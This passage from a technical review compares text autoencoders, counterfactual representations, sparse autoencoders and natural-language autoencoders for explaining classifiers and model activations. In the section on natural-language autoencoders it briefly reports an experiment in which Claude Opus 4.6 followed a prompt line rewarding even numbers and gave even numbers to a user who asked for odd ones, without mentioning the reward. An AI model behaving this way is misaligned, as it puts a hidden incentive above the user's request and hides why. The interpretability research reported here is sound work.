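Carvalho and colleagues paired three encoders (BERT, Flan-T5 and Stella) with four decoders (GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral). They trained each pair on about 12,500 short science statements, first without and then with semantic role labels as an extra input to the encoder. These labels mark who does what to whom. In "animals require oxygen", the subject "animals" is ARG0, "require" is the predicate, and "oxygen" is ARG1.

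The table gives each score without and with the labels. BLEU measures how well the VAE reproduces its input. The z-diff score is the fixed-factor test of Higgins and colleagues, and z-min-var uses the dimension that varies least when a factor is fixed. Informativeness measures how well the latent vector predicts the factors. Lower is better only for z-min-var.

| Encoder | Decoder | BLEU | z-diff | z-min-var | Informativeness |
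|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GPT-2 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| BERT | Qwen | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| BERT | Llama | 0.65 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.43 |
| BERT | Mistral | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| Flan-T5 | GPT-2 | 0.11 → 0.81 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.35 → 0.42 |
| Flan-T5 | Qwen | 0.19 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.39 → 0.43 |
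| Flan-T5 | Llama | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.41 |
| Flan-T5 | Mistral | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.39 → 0.43 |
| Stella | GPT-2 | 0.18 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.65 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Stella | Qwen | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.43 |
| Stella | Llama | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.40 → 0.42 |
| Stella | Mistral | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.46 → 0.39 |

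Larger models didn't help consistently. The smallest pair, BERT with GPT-2, had the best reconstruction, which Carvalho and colleagues attribute to the small latent vector and limited training data. The same setting had the worst z-diff score, 0.43, so a user who chose a generator by reconstruction alone would have picked the least disentangled one by that measure.

The role labels improved reconstruction with every decoder except Mistral. They did little for disentanglement, as z-diff rose in seven pairs and fell in five. Some of the changes are suspiciously large. For Flan-T5 with GPT-2, BLEU rose from 0.11 to 0.81, which could mean that the first training run failed, but we can't tell from one score per setting. The scores may also be too high, because some of the 200 test sentences were also in the training set.

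A larger latent space can make reconstruction nearly perfect. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, used the activations in the middle of a small language model as the latent representation. Their best model reproduced 97.4% of news documents of up to 1,024 tokens word for word. It represented each document with 256 vectors of 896 numbers each, or about 229,000 numbers. The model would make an excellent reconstruction baseline, but it has too many dimensions to inspect one by one. It also differs from a usual VAE because each text has a fixed representation and the KL term applies to a whole batch of texts.

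Carvalho and colleagues also show an interpolation from "a primary schooler" to "a college student", using a LangVAE model trained on dictionary entries. The ten decoded points are "a primary school" (twice), "a junior school" (twice), "a high school" (twice), "a high student", "a college" (twice) and "a student". The level of education rises in a sensible order, but the phrase also switches between naming a person and naming an institution. If a classifier's output changed along this path, it might be responding to either change.

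### Subjects and verbs as regions of latent space

Zhang, who also worked on LangVAE, proposes in the 2026 thesis that a sentence's position in latent space reflects combinations of a role and a word, such as "animals" as ARG0. Each combination would occupy a convex cone, a region that contains every positively weighted sum of its vectors. A sentence with several of these combinations would lie where their cones overlap.

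If this is true, then when two sentences share a subject, every point on the line between their vectors should decode to a sentence with that subject, and so should the sum of the vectors. Zhang tested the sums with a VAE based on Optimus that also received role labels. Adding two vectors preserved the shared feature much more often than subtracting them did, which supports the idea. But addition preserved some features less than 50% of the time, which Zhang attributes to having few examples of them.

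The cluster plots are weaker evidence. In the first plots, the groups of sentences with the same role and word didn't separate well. Zhang then generated more sentences by resampling individual dimensions, kept those that still had the right role and word, and plotted the groups again. The groups now looked separate, but some clumping was inevitable because each new vector shared all but one of its coordinates with an existing one.

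To move a sentence from one region to another, Zhang uses a decision tree:

1. Encode sentences with the verb "cause" and sentences with the verb "mean".
2. Train a decision tree to tell the two groups apart from their latent dimensions.
3. Find a short path through the tree from a "cause" leaf to a "mean" leaf.
4. Change the dimensions on that path one at a time so that they cross the tree's thresholds, and decode after each change.

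The method produced the verb "mean" at a rate of 0.71 when starting from 100 sentences with "cause". This shows real control over the verb, but the rate doesn't measure whether the rest of the sentence stayed the same. In one of Zhang's traversals, the rest often changed. That traversal starts from "fire causes chemical change", and each row keeps the edits from the rows above.

| Dimension edited | Decoded sentence | What changed |
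|---|---|---|
| 6 | fire causes chemical changes | singular to plural |
| 22 | fire causes chemical reactions | object |
| 2 | fire can cause harm to plants | object, and "can" added |
| 27 | smoke can cause harm to organisms | subject and what it harms |
| 14 | fire causes physical harm to objects | subject, type of harm, what it harms, and "can" removed |
| 24 | fire can cause chemical changes | object, and "can" added |
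| 8 | fire destroys material | verb and object |
| 1 | fire means chemical change | verb and object |
| 14 | waste means igneous metal | subject and object |
| 6 | combustion means burning | subject and object |

Only the first two edits made a single small change. Both times the verb changed, the object changed too. Dimensions 6 and 14 also had different effects at different points. Dimension 6 first made a noun plural and later replaced both the subject and the object, so no single label describes it. After five more edits, the traversal ended at "fire is corrosive", which doesn't have the target verb. Zhang explains that sentences with "is" are scattered widely and overlap with the "mean" region.

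Separation scores vary by feature. A classifier distinguished "cause" from "mean" with an accuracy of 0.87, but "if … then" sentences from simple statements with only 0.58. For telling "water" from "something" as ARG1, accuracy was 0.95 but recall was only 0.48. If the groups were equally large, a recall of 0.48 for one of them would limit accuracy to 0.74, so one group was probably much larger, and always guessing that group would then have scored at least 90%.

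### Pulling the regions apart

Zhang calls the overlap between regions a limitation and tries to reduce it with an invertible neural network, which converts one vector into another and can exactly reverse the conversion. The network sits on top of a frozen autoencoder made from BERT and GPT-2. Training pulls sentences with the same role and word towards a common centre.

The measured gain in separation was small. A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy rose from 0.911 in Optimus to 0.922 for four verbs, and from 0.972 to 0.979 for four subjects. Without the role and word labels, the same invertible network scored lower than Optimus on both.

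Zhang interpolated from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive". Optimus kept the verb "require" in only five of ten sentences and otherwise produced verbs such as "convert" and "eat", while the supervised network kept it in all ten. This result is close to what a classifier test needs, because the subject and object changed while the verb stayed fixed. But the supervised network also produced "animals require food for survival" four times in a row, so it made fewer distinct changes than the number of steps suggests.

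Zhang also measures smoothness by dividing the distance in meaning between the first and last sentences by the total distance along the path. A direct path scores 1, and detours lower the score.

| Generator | Average smoothness |
|---|---|
| DAAE | 0.055 |
| β-VAE | 0.198 |
| Optimus | 0.220 |
| BERT and GPT-2 as a plain autoencoder | 0.259 |
| The same autoencoder with the supervised invertible network | 0.282 |

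Even the best path was therefore roughly three and a half times as long as a direct one. The plain autoencoder beat Optimus, so adding a KL term doesn't always make interpolation smoother. The DAAE came last here, although it was a much better generator than the VAEs for XPROA. The two studies used different data and models, but the contrast suggests that XPROA's search depends less on smooth interpolation between distant sentences than on accurate reconstruction and on similar texts lying close together.

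### Reasoning rules

The rule that leads from a premise to a conclusion is a more abstract feature than a verb. In *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) tried to give each rule its own region of a 32-dimensional latent space. Their rules were seven mathematical operations (such as differentiation and integration), 24 patterns of syllogism, and ten types of inference between science statements.

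The model has two BERT encoders and a decoder based on Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. For each new problem, the system retrieves 12 similar solved examples of the same rule. The first encoder turns these examples into latent vectors, and the decoder writes the conclusion from their average. The second encoder receives only the new problem and the name of its rule. A KL term pulls the two encoders' distributions together, and a classifier predicts the rule from the latent space. The classifier's weight in the training loss sets how strongly the rule labels shape the latent space.

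With a weight of 1, the latent vectors formed visible clusters by rule. The gradients for different rules were also nearly perpendicular, so training on one rule barely interfered with another. With a weight of 0.1, the clusters disappeared, even though the encoder's input included the name of the rule. The VAE organised its latent space by rule only when the training loss required it, as we would expect from the proof that unsupervised training can't guarantee disentanglement. Including the rule's name in the input also makes the clusters less impressive, since the encoder only had to preserve a label it had been given.

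Stronger separation made the model worse at its task. The table shows accuracy for the best way of feeding the latent vector to the decoder, which is to add it to the decoder's attention queries.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics with new variables | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without a VAE | 0.380 | 0.019 | 0.70 |
| VAE, classifier weight 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.019 | 0.86 |
| VAE, classifier weight 1 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 0.33 |

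The middle column, where the test expressions used a different set of variables, matters most for interpreting the clusters. Accuracy there fell to about 2% with or without a VAE. A system that had learned differentiation as a general rule could differentiate a function of *u* as easily as a function of *x*. Zhang and colleagues define a rule as a memorised pattern of inputs and outputs and say that generalisation was not their aim. A cluster labelled "differentiation" therefore shows which label its examples had, but moving a vector into it may not make the decoder differentiate.

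### Finding strategies without labels

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) explain in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* why powerful pretrained decoders make the problem harder. They wanted a latent variable *z* to represent the strategy a language model uses to solve a problem, such as which sorting algorithm it follows. The pretrained model already predicts its own answers as well as possible without *z*, so a solution that ignores *z* is optimal from the first training step. In their experiments, standard VAE training did leave *z* unused.

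Their remedy gives more weight to words that the original model found hard to predict, since these are often where strategies diverge. Suppose three words have surprisals (negative log-probabilities) of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1. With weights proportional to surprisal, the first word gets 91% of the weight, so the latent vector is useful mainly if it helps predict that word. They also measure the improvement as a fraction of the original model's loss, so that the KL term doesn't outweigh it.

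On a set of algorithmic tasks, this method recovered latent values that matched known strategies, although training used no strategy labels. The weighting provides the inductive bias that unsupervised disentanglement requires. It suits tasks in which a few early choices determine the rest of the answer, but it may not suit a film review, where the hardest word to predict could be an actor's name.

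Altabaa and Lafferty also distinguish two requirements that are easy to confuse when reading a traversal. Changing *z* should change the strategy for a given problem, and the same value of *z* should mean the same strategy across related problems. Dimensions 6 and 14 in the traversal from "fire causes chemical change" meet a version of the first requirement but fail the second.

### Directions that change a word

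The repeated sentences in the interpolations suggest that latent space has flat areas, where the decoded sentence stays the same, separated by sudden changes. Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, measured this effect in a different kind of text autoencoder. The main one, ELF-B, has a vector of 512 numbers for each token instead of one vector for the whole sentence. Its decoder scores each possible token with a weighted sum of those numbers and picks the highest-scoring token.

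Wang studied generators that produce such vectors from noise in a few steps. The generators' errors ruin the text even when random errors of the same size do no harm. Wang compared a one-step generator's error with random noise of the same length at 5,000 token positions.

| Change to the latent vector | Rise in cross-entropy | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's error | 6.07 | 70.4% |
| Random noise of the same length | 0.13 | 3.3% |

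Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the correct token. A rise of 6.07 means that the correct token's typical probability fell by a factor of more than 400, while a rise of 0.13 means that it fell by about 12%. The decoder got 3.3% of tokens wrong without noise, so the random noise caused essentially no additional errors.

This happens because the choice of token depends on only a few directions in the latent space. Suppose a latent vector has three coordinates, and the score for "good" is the first coordinate and the score for "bad" is its negative. At (0.5, 2, −1), the decoder writes "good". Adding (0, 3, 3) leaves the word unchanged, but adding the much shorter vector (−0.6, 0, 0) changes it to "bad". In ELF-B, 97% to 99% of the generator's error lay in directions that don't affect the scores, and the small remainder caused the damage.

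Random noise rarely has a large component in any particular direction. In ELF-B, the median distance from a latent vector to the nearest boundary between two tokens was 5.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 coordinates has a length of about 22.6, four times that distance. But its component towards any one boundary has a standard deviation of only 1, so the chance of crossing a boundary 5.6 away is about one in a hundred million, whereas a move of 5.6 straight towards that boundary always reaches it.

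The change is also abrupt. As Wang scaled up the generator's error from zero, the cross-entropy stayed low until the error reached about 80% of its full size, then climbed steeply. Averaging the decoder's scores over random noise didn't make the rise more gradual, because most of the noise was in directions that had no effect.

### What this suggests for random perturbation

ELF-B isn't a sentence VAE, so sentence VAEs may not behave the same way. A sentence VAE encodes the whole text as one vector and usually generates one word at a time, so changing one word can alter everything after it. Because the vector has only 32 or 128 dimensions, it may also have fewer directions that have no effect.

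There are still good reasons to expect similar behaviour. Wang tested three other text autoencoders, including a VAE with a latent dimension of 16. Moving the VAE's latent vectors to the nearest boundary changed 77% of tokens, while random moves of the same length changed almost none. VAE training also trains the decoder to recover the same text despite random noise of the encoder's usual size.

If this holds for sentence VAEs, drawing random latent vectors around a text is a poor way to build a neighbourhood. Small noise would mostly return copies of the original, which the classifier would all label the same way. That could be mistaken for robustness, but it wouldn't show which features the classifier relies on. Larger noise would change several words at once. A study that samples at random should therefore report how many of the decoded texts differ from the reconstruction and by how many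 words.

A directed search avoids most of the wasted samples. XPROA moves between real texts with different labels, and Zhang's decision tree picks dimensions associated with a chosen feature. Moving towards the decoder's nearest word boundary would also change the text efficiently, but it introduces whichever new word the decoder was closest to writing, which may not matter to the classifier.

None of these works tests a separate classifier. The classifiers in Zhang's thesis predict roles and words from latent vectors, the rule classifier is part of the VAE's training, and Wang studies how the decoder chooses tokens. These works show how well a generator can control its own sentences, but not whether those sentences would reveal what a spam filter or sentiment model relies on.

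A practical test could compare decoded sentences without relying on what each latent dimension supposedly means. Zhang's traversal contains "fire causes chemical change" and "fire means chemical change", which differ only in the verb, although eight edits separate them. A program that labels semantic roles could search thousands of decoded sentences for such pairs, and the classifier could then label both sentences in each pair. This would work even if the latent dimensions were tangled, as long as the generator produced enough pairs that differ only in the feature being tested.

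## Testing reliance without a VAE: counterfactual representations and sparse autoencoders

A sentence VAE rarely has a latent dimension that changes one named feature and nothing else. Someone who knows which feature to test, such as the gender of the person in a biography, can use labelled examples to find a direction for it without a VAE. Other methods keep an autoencoder but replace the VAE's short latent vector with thousands of mostly inactive features, or with a written description. These methods differ in how much labelling they need, whether the changed feature has a name, and how a user can check the result.

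### Changing one labelled concept

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change one labelled concept in the text representation and preserve as much of the rest as they can. Like CUE, the method produces a vector instead of a sentence, but here the user knows what the change is supposed to mean.

Let X be the text representation, and let Z be 1 for biographies of women and 0 for biographies of men. If a share p of the biographies are about women, the covariance between X and Z is

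Cov(X, Z) = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average representations of the two groups. It points from one average to the other. Removing that direction gives both groups the same average and makes the covariance zero. By a theorem of Belrose and colleagues (2023), a linear classifier then can't use the remaining vector to predict gender any better than a constant guess. A concept with *k* values has up to *k* − 1 such directions.

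The intervention works as follows.

1. Split each representation into x∥, the part along the concept's direction, and x⊥, the part perpendicular to it.
2. For each value *z* of the concept, take only the texts with that value and fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥.
3. To change a text's concept to *z*, keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with the regression's prediction, W(z) x⊥ + b(z).
4. Run the classification layer on the new vector.

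In an invented two-dimensional example, each biography has coordinates (x∥, x⊥). The regression for women is x∥ = 1 + 0.5 x⊥, and the one for men is x∥ = −1 + 0.25 x⊥. A woman's biography lies at (1.7, 2). Changing her gender to male sets x∥ to −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so the counterfactual representation is (−0.5, 2). The regression is used rather than the simpler men's average of −1 because men's biographies with x⊥ = 2 tend to have x∥ near −0.5.

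Suppose the classifier's log-odds for "nurse" are x∥ − 0.5 x⊥. They fall from 0.7 to −1.5, which lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.67 to 0.18.

Something other than gender also contributes to that change. If we set the biography's gender to female, which it already is, the regression gives x∥ = 2 instead of the original 1.7, and the probability rises to 0.73. This happens because the regression replaces this woman's own value with the typical value for women like her. This second probability is the counterpart of a VAE's reconstruction baseline. Measured from it, the effect of gender is −0.55, and replacing the individual value contributes +0.06. Lemberger and Saillenfest compare counterfactuals with the original representation, so their estimates combine both effects.

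They justify using an average with Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals, in which one infers the unobserved circumstances of a case, changes one variable and recomputes the outcome. In the example, the woman's value is 0.3 below the regression line for women. They assume that this gap doesn't help predict where she would lie relative to the line for men, so the counterfactual is a range of possible values, and the method returns its mean. Drawing random values from the range instead didn't significantly improve their results.

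The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Gender may remain in x⊥ in a form that a network with hidden layers could detect. This was not a problem in the experiments, which used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on BERT's representations.

### Comparison with edited texts

Most of the perturbation studies described so far had no correct answer to compare their results with. Lemberger and Saillenfest had two datasets that pair each text with an edited version differing in one concept, so they could compare the classifier's response to the changed vector with its response to the edited text.

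The first dataset, EEEC+, contains 40,000 short texts built from templates. Each text names a person and states a mood, and the classifier has to identify the mood. A program changes the person's gender by turning "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" into "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". In the balanced version, mood is unrelated to gender and race. In the version skewed by gender, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others are about women, so a classifier can learn to associate women with joy. The version skewed by race is built the same way, with Black Americans in place of women.

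The table shows how often the edited text and the changed vector led to the same predicted mood, and how far each moved the prediction. The effect is the amount of probability that shifts between moods, averaged over the test texts.

| Concept | Training data | Same predicted mood | Effect of editing the text | Effect of changing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | balanced | 83% | 0.159 | 0.013 |
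| Gender | skewed | 72% | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | balanced | 83% | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | skewed | 74% | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The changed vectors clearly distinguish the biased classifiers from the unbiased ones. The edited texts do so much less clearly, because they shift even the unbiased classifiers' outputs by about 0.16. Part of the reason may be that the edit also replaces one first name with another, and BERT's representation depends on the particular name. The effect averages the sizes of the shifts, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. Replacing one female name with another, such as "Heidi" with "Claire", would show how much a new name matters when the gender stays the same. Without this control, the edited texts aren't a clean standard for the effect of gender.

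With skewed data, the changed vectors overestimate the effect, possibly because of the skew itself. Half of the texts about women are joyful, compared with about 6% of the texts about men, so the direction from the men's average to the women's average also points towards joy. If Lemberger and Saillenfest fitted the intervention to these texts, changing the gender also changed the mood somewhat. Correlated concepts cause the same problem here as words that change together did for SocRat.

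Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect instead that a small fraction of poor counterfactuals distorts the average. They sorted the texts by how well the two predictions agreed, then calculated the correlation between the two estimated effects as they added texts with worse agreement. For gender, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for the best 66% of texts and above 0.5 for the best 91%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting texts on which the predictions agree makes the effects correlate. A user without the edited texts also couldn't tell which texts belong to the best 66%.

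The second dataset, CEBaB, is more realistic. It contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. The classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. A simple rival method looks for another real review whose opinions match those of the edited one. The table shows the average change in the predicted rating when one opinion goes from negative to positive.

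| Aspect | Human edit | Changed vector | Matched review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The changed vectors get the direction right and correctly rank food first and noise last, but the matched reviews are closer to the human edits in every row. Reviewers who dislike the service probably often dislike the food too, which would explain why changing "service" in the vector has too large an effect. The changed vectors do better when an opinion is removed from the review instead of reversed, with an average error of 0.15 stars over those eight comparisons, against 0.22 for the matched reviews.

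For individual reviews, both methods were only moderately better than chance. The distance between the predicted and actual changes in the five rating probabilities was 0.71 for the changed vectors, 0.81 for matched reviews and 0.93 for random guesses, with standard deviations of 0.10 or more. Matched reviews did slightly better when scored only on which ratings gained and lost probability. Changing the vectors therefore seems better suited to measuring a classifier's average reliance on a concept than to explaining one prediction.

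### Gender and occupation

Lemberger and Saillenfest then applied the method to BiasInBios, a set of about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. They looked for biographies that the classifier labelled correctly only after they changed the gender.

The largest effect was on male interior designers. Of those the classifier identified correctly after the change to female, it had previously labelled 38% as architects. Among women, the largest effect was on surgeons, 11% of whom it had previously labelled as physicians. The results also included eight of the ten pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2019 by swapping words such as "he" and "she". The percentages are reported without counts, so some may be based on few biographies.

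Swapping pronouns leaves the rest of a biography intact, including details more common among women, whereas the vector method changes everything that varies with gender along the chosen direction. Agreement between the two methods suggests that the bias isn't an artefact of either, but neither isolates gender completely.

The same vectors can also be used as training data. For every biography in the training set, Lemberger and Saillenfest added a counterfactual version with the same occupation but the opposite gender. They compared this with training only on x⊥, the representation with the gender direction removed.

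| Training data | Accuracy | Measured effect of changing gender | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Original and counterfactual vectors | 79.1% | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| x⊥ only | 79.1% | 0.000 | 0.059 |

The last column is the average difference in how often the classifier recognises men and women in the same occupation. This difference fell by only about 15%, although the measured effect of changing gender almost disappeared.

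The two results are compatible because the intervention leaves x⊥ unchanged, so a classifier that uses only x⊥ scores exactly zero in the third column, however unequally it treats men and women. The remaining gap may come from details in the biographies that correlate with gender, or from real differences between the men's and women's careers. A zero rules out reliance on the chosen direction, but it doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Deleting the direction worked as well as adding the counterfactuals and required less computation.

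A changed vector can't be read like a sentence, but one can look for the real text whose vector is nearest. Lemberger and Saillenfest tried this with vectors for single words. Changing the gender turned "bridesmaids" into "groomsmen" and "king" into "queen", but it turned "feminist" into "marxist". The same search among sentence vectors would give users a sentence to read, though it might also differ from the original in other ways.

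### Sparse autoencoders

The method above can test only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It encodes a language model's internal vector *x* as a much longer vector *f* and decodes that back into *x*:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the entries of *f* to zero and lets none of them be negative. A common form of the training loss is

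loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any one text. The autoencoder uses no random sampling and no prior. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, and increasing its activation moves the reconstruction along that column.

Unlike a VAE, which compresses a text into fewer numbers, a sparse autoencoder turns a language model's vector for the text into a longer one. It does this because a language model seems to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The longer vector gives each feature its own entry.

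Sparsity also helps with the rotation problem that affected CUE and the unsupervised VAEs. Suppose two texts have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the entries of each code add up to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each code two entries of size 0.71. Their sizes add up to about 1.41, so the penalty is higher. Rotation now changes the loss, and training favours axes on which most texts have few active features. This inductive bias does not guarantee that the features are meaningful, and a single feature can still respond to several unrelated things.

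### Features of machine-written text

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to distinguish texts by people from texts by language models. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and encoded the model's internal vectors with an existing sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features. They summed each feature's values over all the words in the text, then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to classify the texts from these totals.

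In the paper's chart, the sparse features gave better results than Gemma's own averaged vectors, both on texts like the training data and on new kinds of text. At layer 16, the detector also beat the best previous system on this dataset. Only 1% to 2% of the features, or roughly 160 to 320, accounted for 90% of the improvement from XGBoost's splits.

Some features could detect machine-written text almost on their own. The table gives the macro F1 score of a simple threshold on one feature. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human texts and machine texts, and a perfect score is 1.

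| Type of text | Feature 3608 | Feature 6587 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Medicine | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| WikiHow | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| arXiv (research papers) | 0.57 | 0.77 |

For these two features, checking whether the feature was active anywhere in the text worked about as well as choosing a threshold. This rule is much easier to inspect than a latent vector whose dimensions are always active. Detectors built on autoencoders for two other language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-160M, had similar accuracy on familiar kinds of text but did worse on new ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues trained those detectors on less data, which may explain part of the difference.

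The features have numbers but no names. To find out what they represent, Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts with the highest values. They also changed one feature at a time while Gemma was writing and had GPT-4o describe the effect. This second technique, called steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to Gemma's internal vectors:

x′ = x + λ × A × d

Here *d* is the feature's column in W_dec, *A* is its highest value in a reference dataset, and λ sets the strength and sign of the change. For feature 3608, a λ of 2 or more led to long, complicated sentences, and −2 or less led to short, choppy ones. At high values, feature 6587 produced long introductions, and feature 8264 produced text that repeated the same ideas.

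Reading the texts sometimes gives a different answer from steering. Judging by the texts, feature 3608 responds to out-of-place numbers, brackets and scientific-looking words. One of its top examples is a list of graduation tips that degenerates into bare numbers up to 90. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, links it to mathematical expressions. Steering suggests that feature 1416 makes writing more philosophical or metaphorical, but in real texts its highest values occur in documents that lost their formulas during conversion. A name based on one method can therefore mislead someone who uses the other.

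The detector may also pick up flaws in the dataset. For example, many of the human texts have a space before each comma, probably because of how they were prepared. Feature 8689 is among the best for detecting GPT models, and steering links it to excessive use of synonyms, but it also reacts strongly to ellipses of more than three dots. Kuznetsov and colleagues searched for features that responded consistently to text length, odd punctuation or deliberate attempts to fool detectors. Few of these were among the most important features for detection. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, especially because summing a feature's values over all the words gives long texts more chances to score highly.

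Steering changed the text that Gemma wrote, not the detector's classification of an existing text, so it is evidence about what a feature means. The single-feature scores measure how well a feature predicts the label. To measure how much the detector relies on a feature, one could set the feature's total to zero and run XGBoost again, which needs no decoder. One could also run the detector on texts that Gemma wrote at several steering strengths. All of these texts are machine-written, so a sharp change in the classification would reveal a dependence on style, and a person could read the texts to see what else had changed.

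### Editing a sentence through one feature

Sparse features can also be used to vary an existing sentence when a text autoencoder supplies the vectors. One encodes the sentence, increases a feature, and decodes the result. In a 2024 demonstration, a sparse autoencoder learned its features from about 31 million sentences, and GPT-4 suggested a name for each feature.

One of the named features was "Nautical terms and situations". Editing with this feature turned a passage about software that helps people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" into one about ships. The last sentence of the edited passage read "She trains her crew to become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers." The edit preserved the structure well, but it changed the writer from "I" to "she". If a classifier's label changed, the nautical words or the pronoun might be responsible.

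The simplest edit adds the feature's direction to the sentence vector. This also changes other features, because their directions overlap. The method in the example above starts with this simple edit, then adjusts the vector by gradient descent until all the sparse autoencoder's features have the intended values. This preserved more of the wording than addition alone, but the pronoun still changed. That change may have come from the decoder or from information that the sparse features don't capture.

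To check the name it gave each feature, GPT-4 estimated what share of the strongly activating sentences fitted the name and what share of the inactive ones did. The name's score was the difference between the two shares. A name such as "factual English sentences" that fits 90% of the active sentences and 85% of the inactive ones scores only 0.05, so it explains almost nothing about the feature. The check covered only the strongest examples, so it could miss a second meaning that appears at lower activation values.

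### Descriptions as a latent space

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the latent vector with ordinary text. Their system, developed at Anthropic, explains the internal vectors of language models and not the decisions of a separate classifier. Two language models form the autoencoder:

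1. The verbalizer receives an internal vector *h* and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover *h*.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

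FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always guessing the mean vector gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. With an average error of 0.1 and an average distance from the mean of 0.4, the FVE would be 0.75.

Starting from untrained copies of the model produced nonsense, so both parts were first trained on summaries of the input texts written by Claude. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful for predicting known facts about the input or the model's behaviour.

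A researcher can edit a description and see how the model's output changes. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually answered with an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description for one point in the prompt. They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before the edit, and more often than after a random change.

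The random control is valuable, but it doesn't show that the original description was true. The reconstructor is a language model and already represents the difference between a reward and a penalty. Its vector for that difference might have affected the answer regardless of the rest of the description. A stricter control would make the same replacement in a description of an unrelated text. The behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

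### Good reconstruction with false descriptions

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and so were claims that recurred at several points in the text.

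Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the differences were too noisy to verify individual claims.

Researchers have since tested what happens when the starting summaries are deliberately wrong. They trained two of these autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Claude wrote the starting summaries for both, using its best guesses about the model's internal processing for one and implausible guesses for the other. A newer Claude model then judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each autoencoder.

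| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two reconstruct almost equally well, though one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the better descriptions less plausible. The test used one small model and relatively little data, so the rates may not hold for larger systems. But it shows that FVE can be high even when almost everything in the description is false.

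The training loss allows this because a description affects the loss only through the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. If the verbalizer writes "a book about gardening" for every text about exercise and "a history of kings" for every recipe, the reconstructor can learn to turn "gardening" into an exercise vector and "kings" into a recipe vector. The reconstruction would then be perfect even though every description is false. Swapping the meanings of descriptions leaves the loss unchanged, just as rotating the axes of a latent space does.

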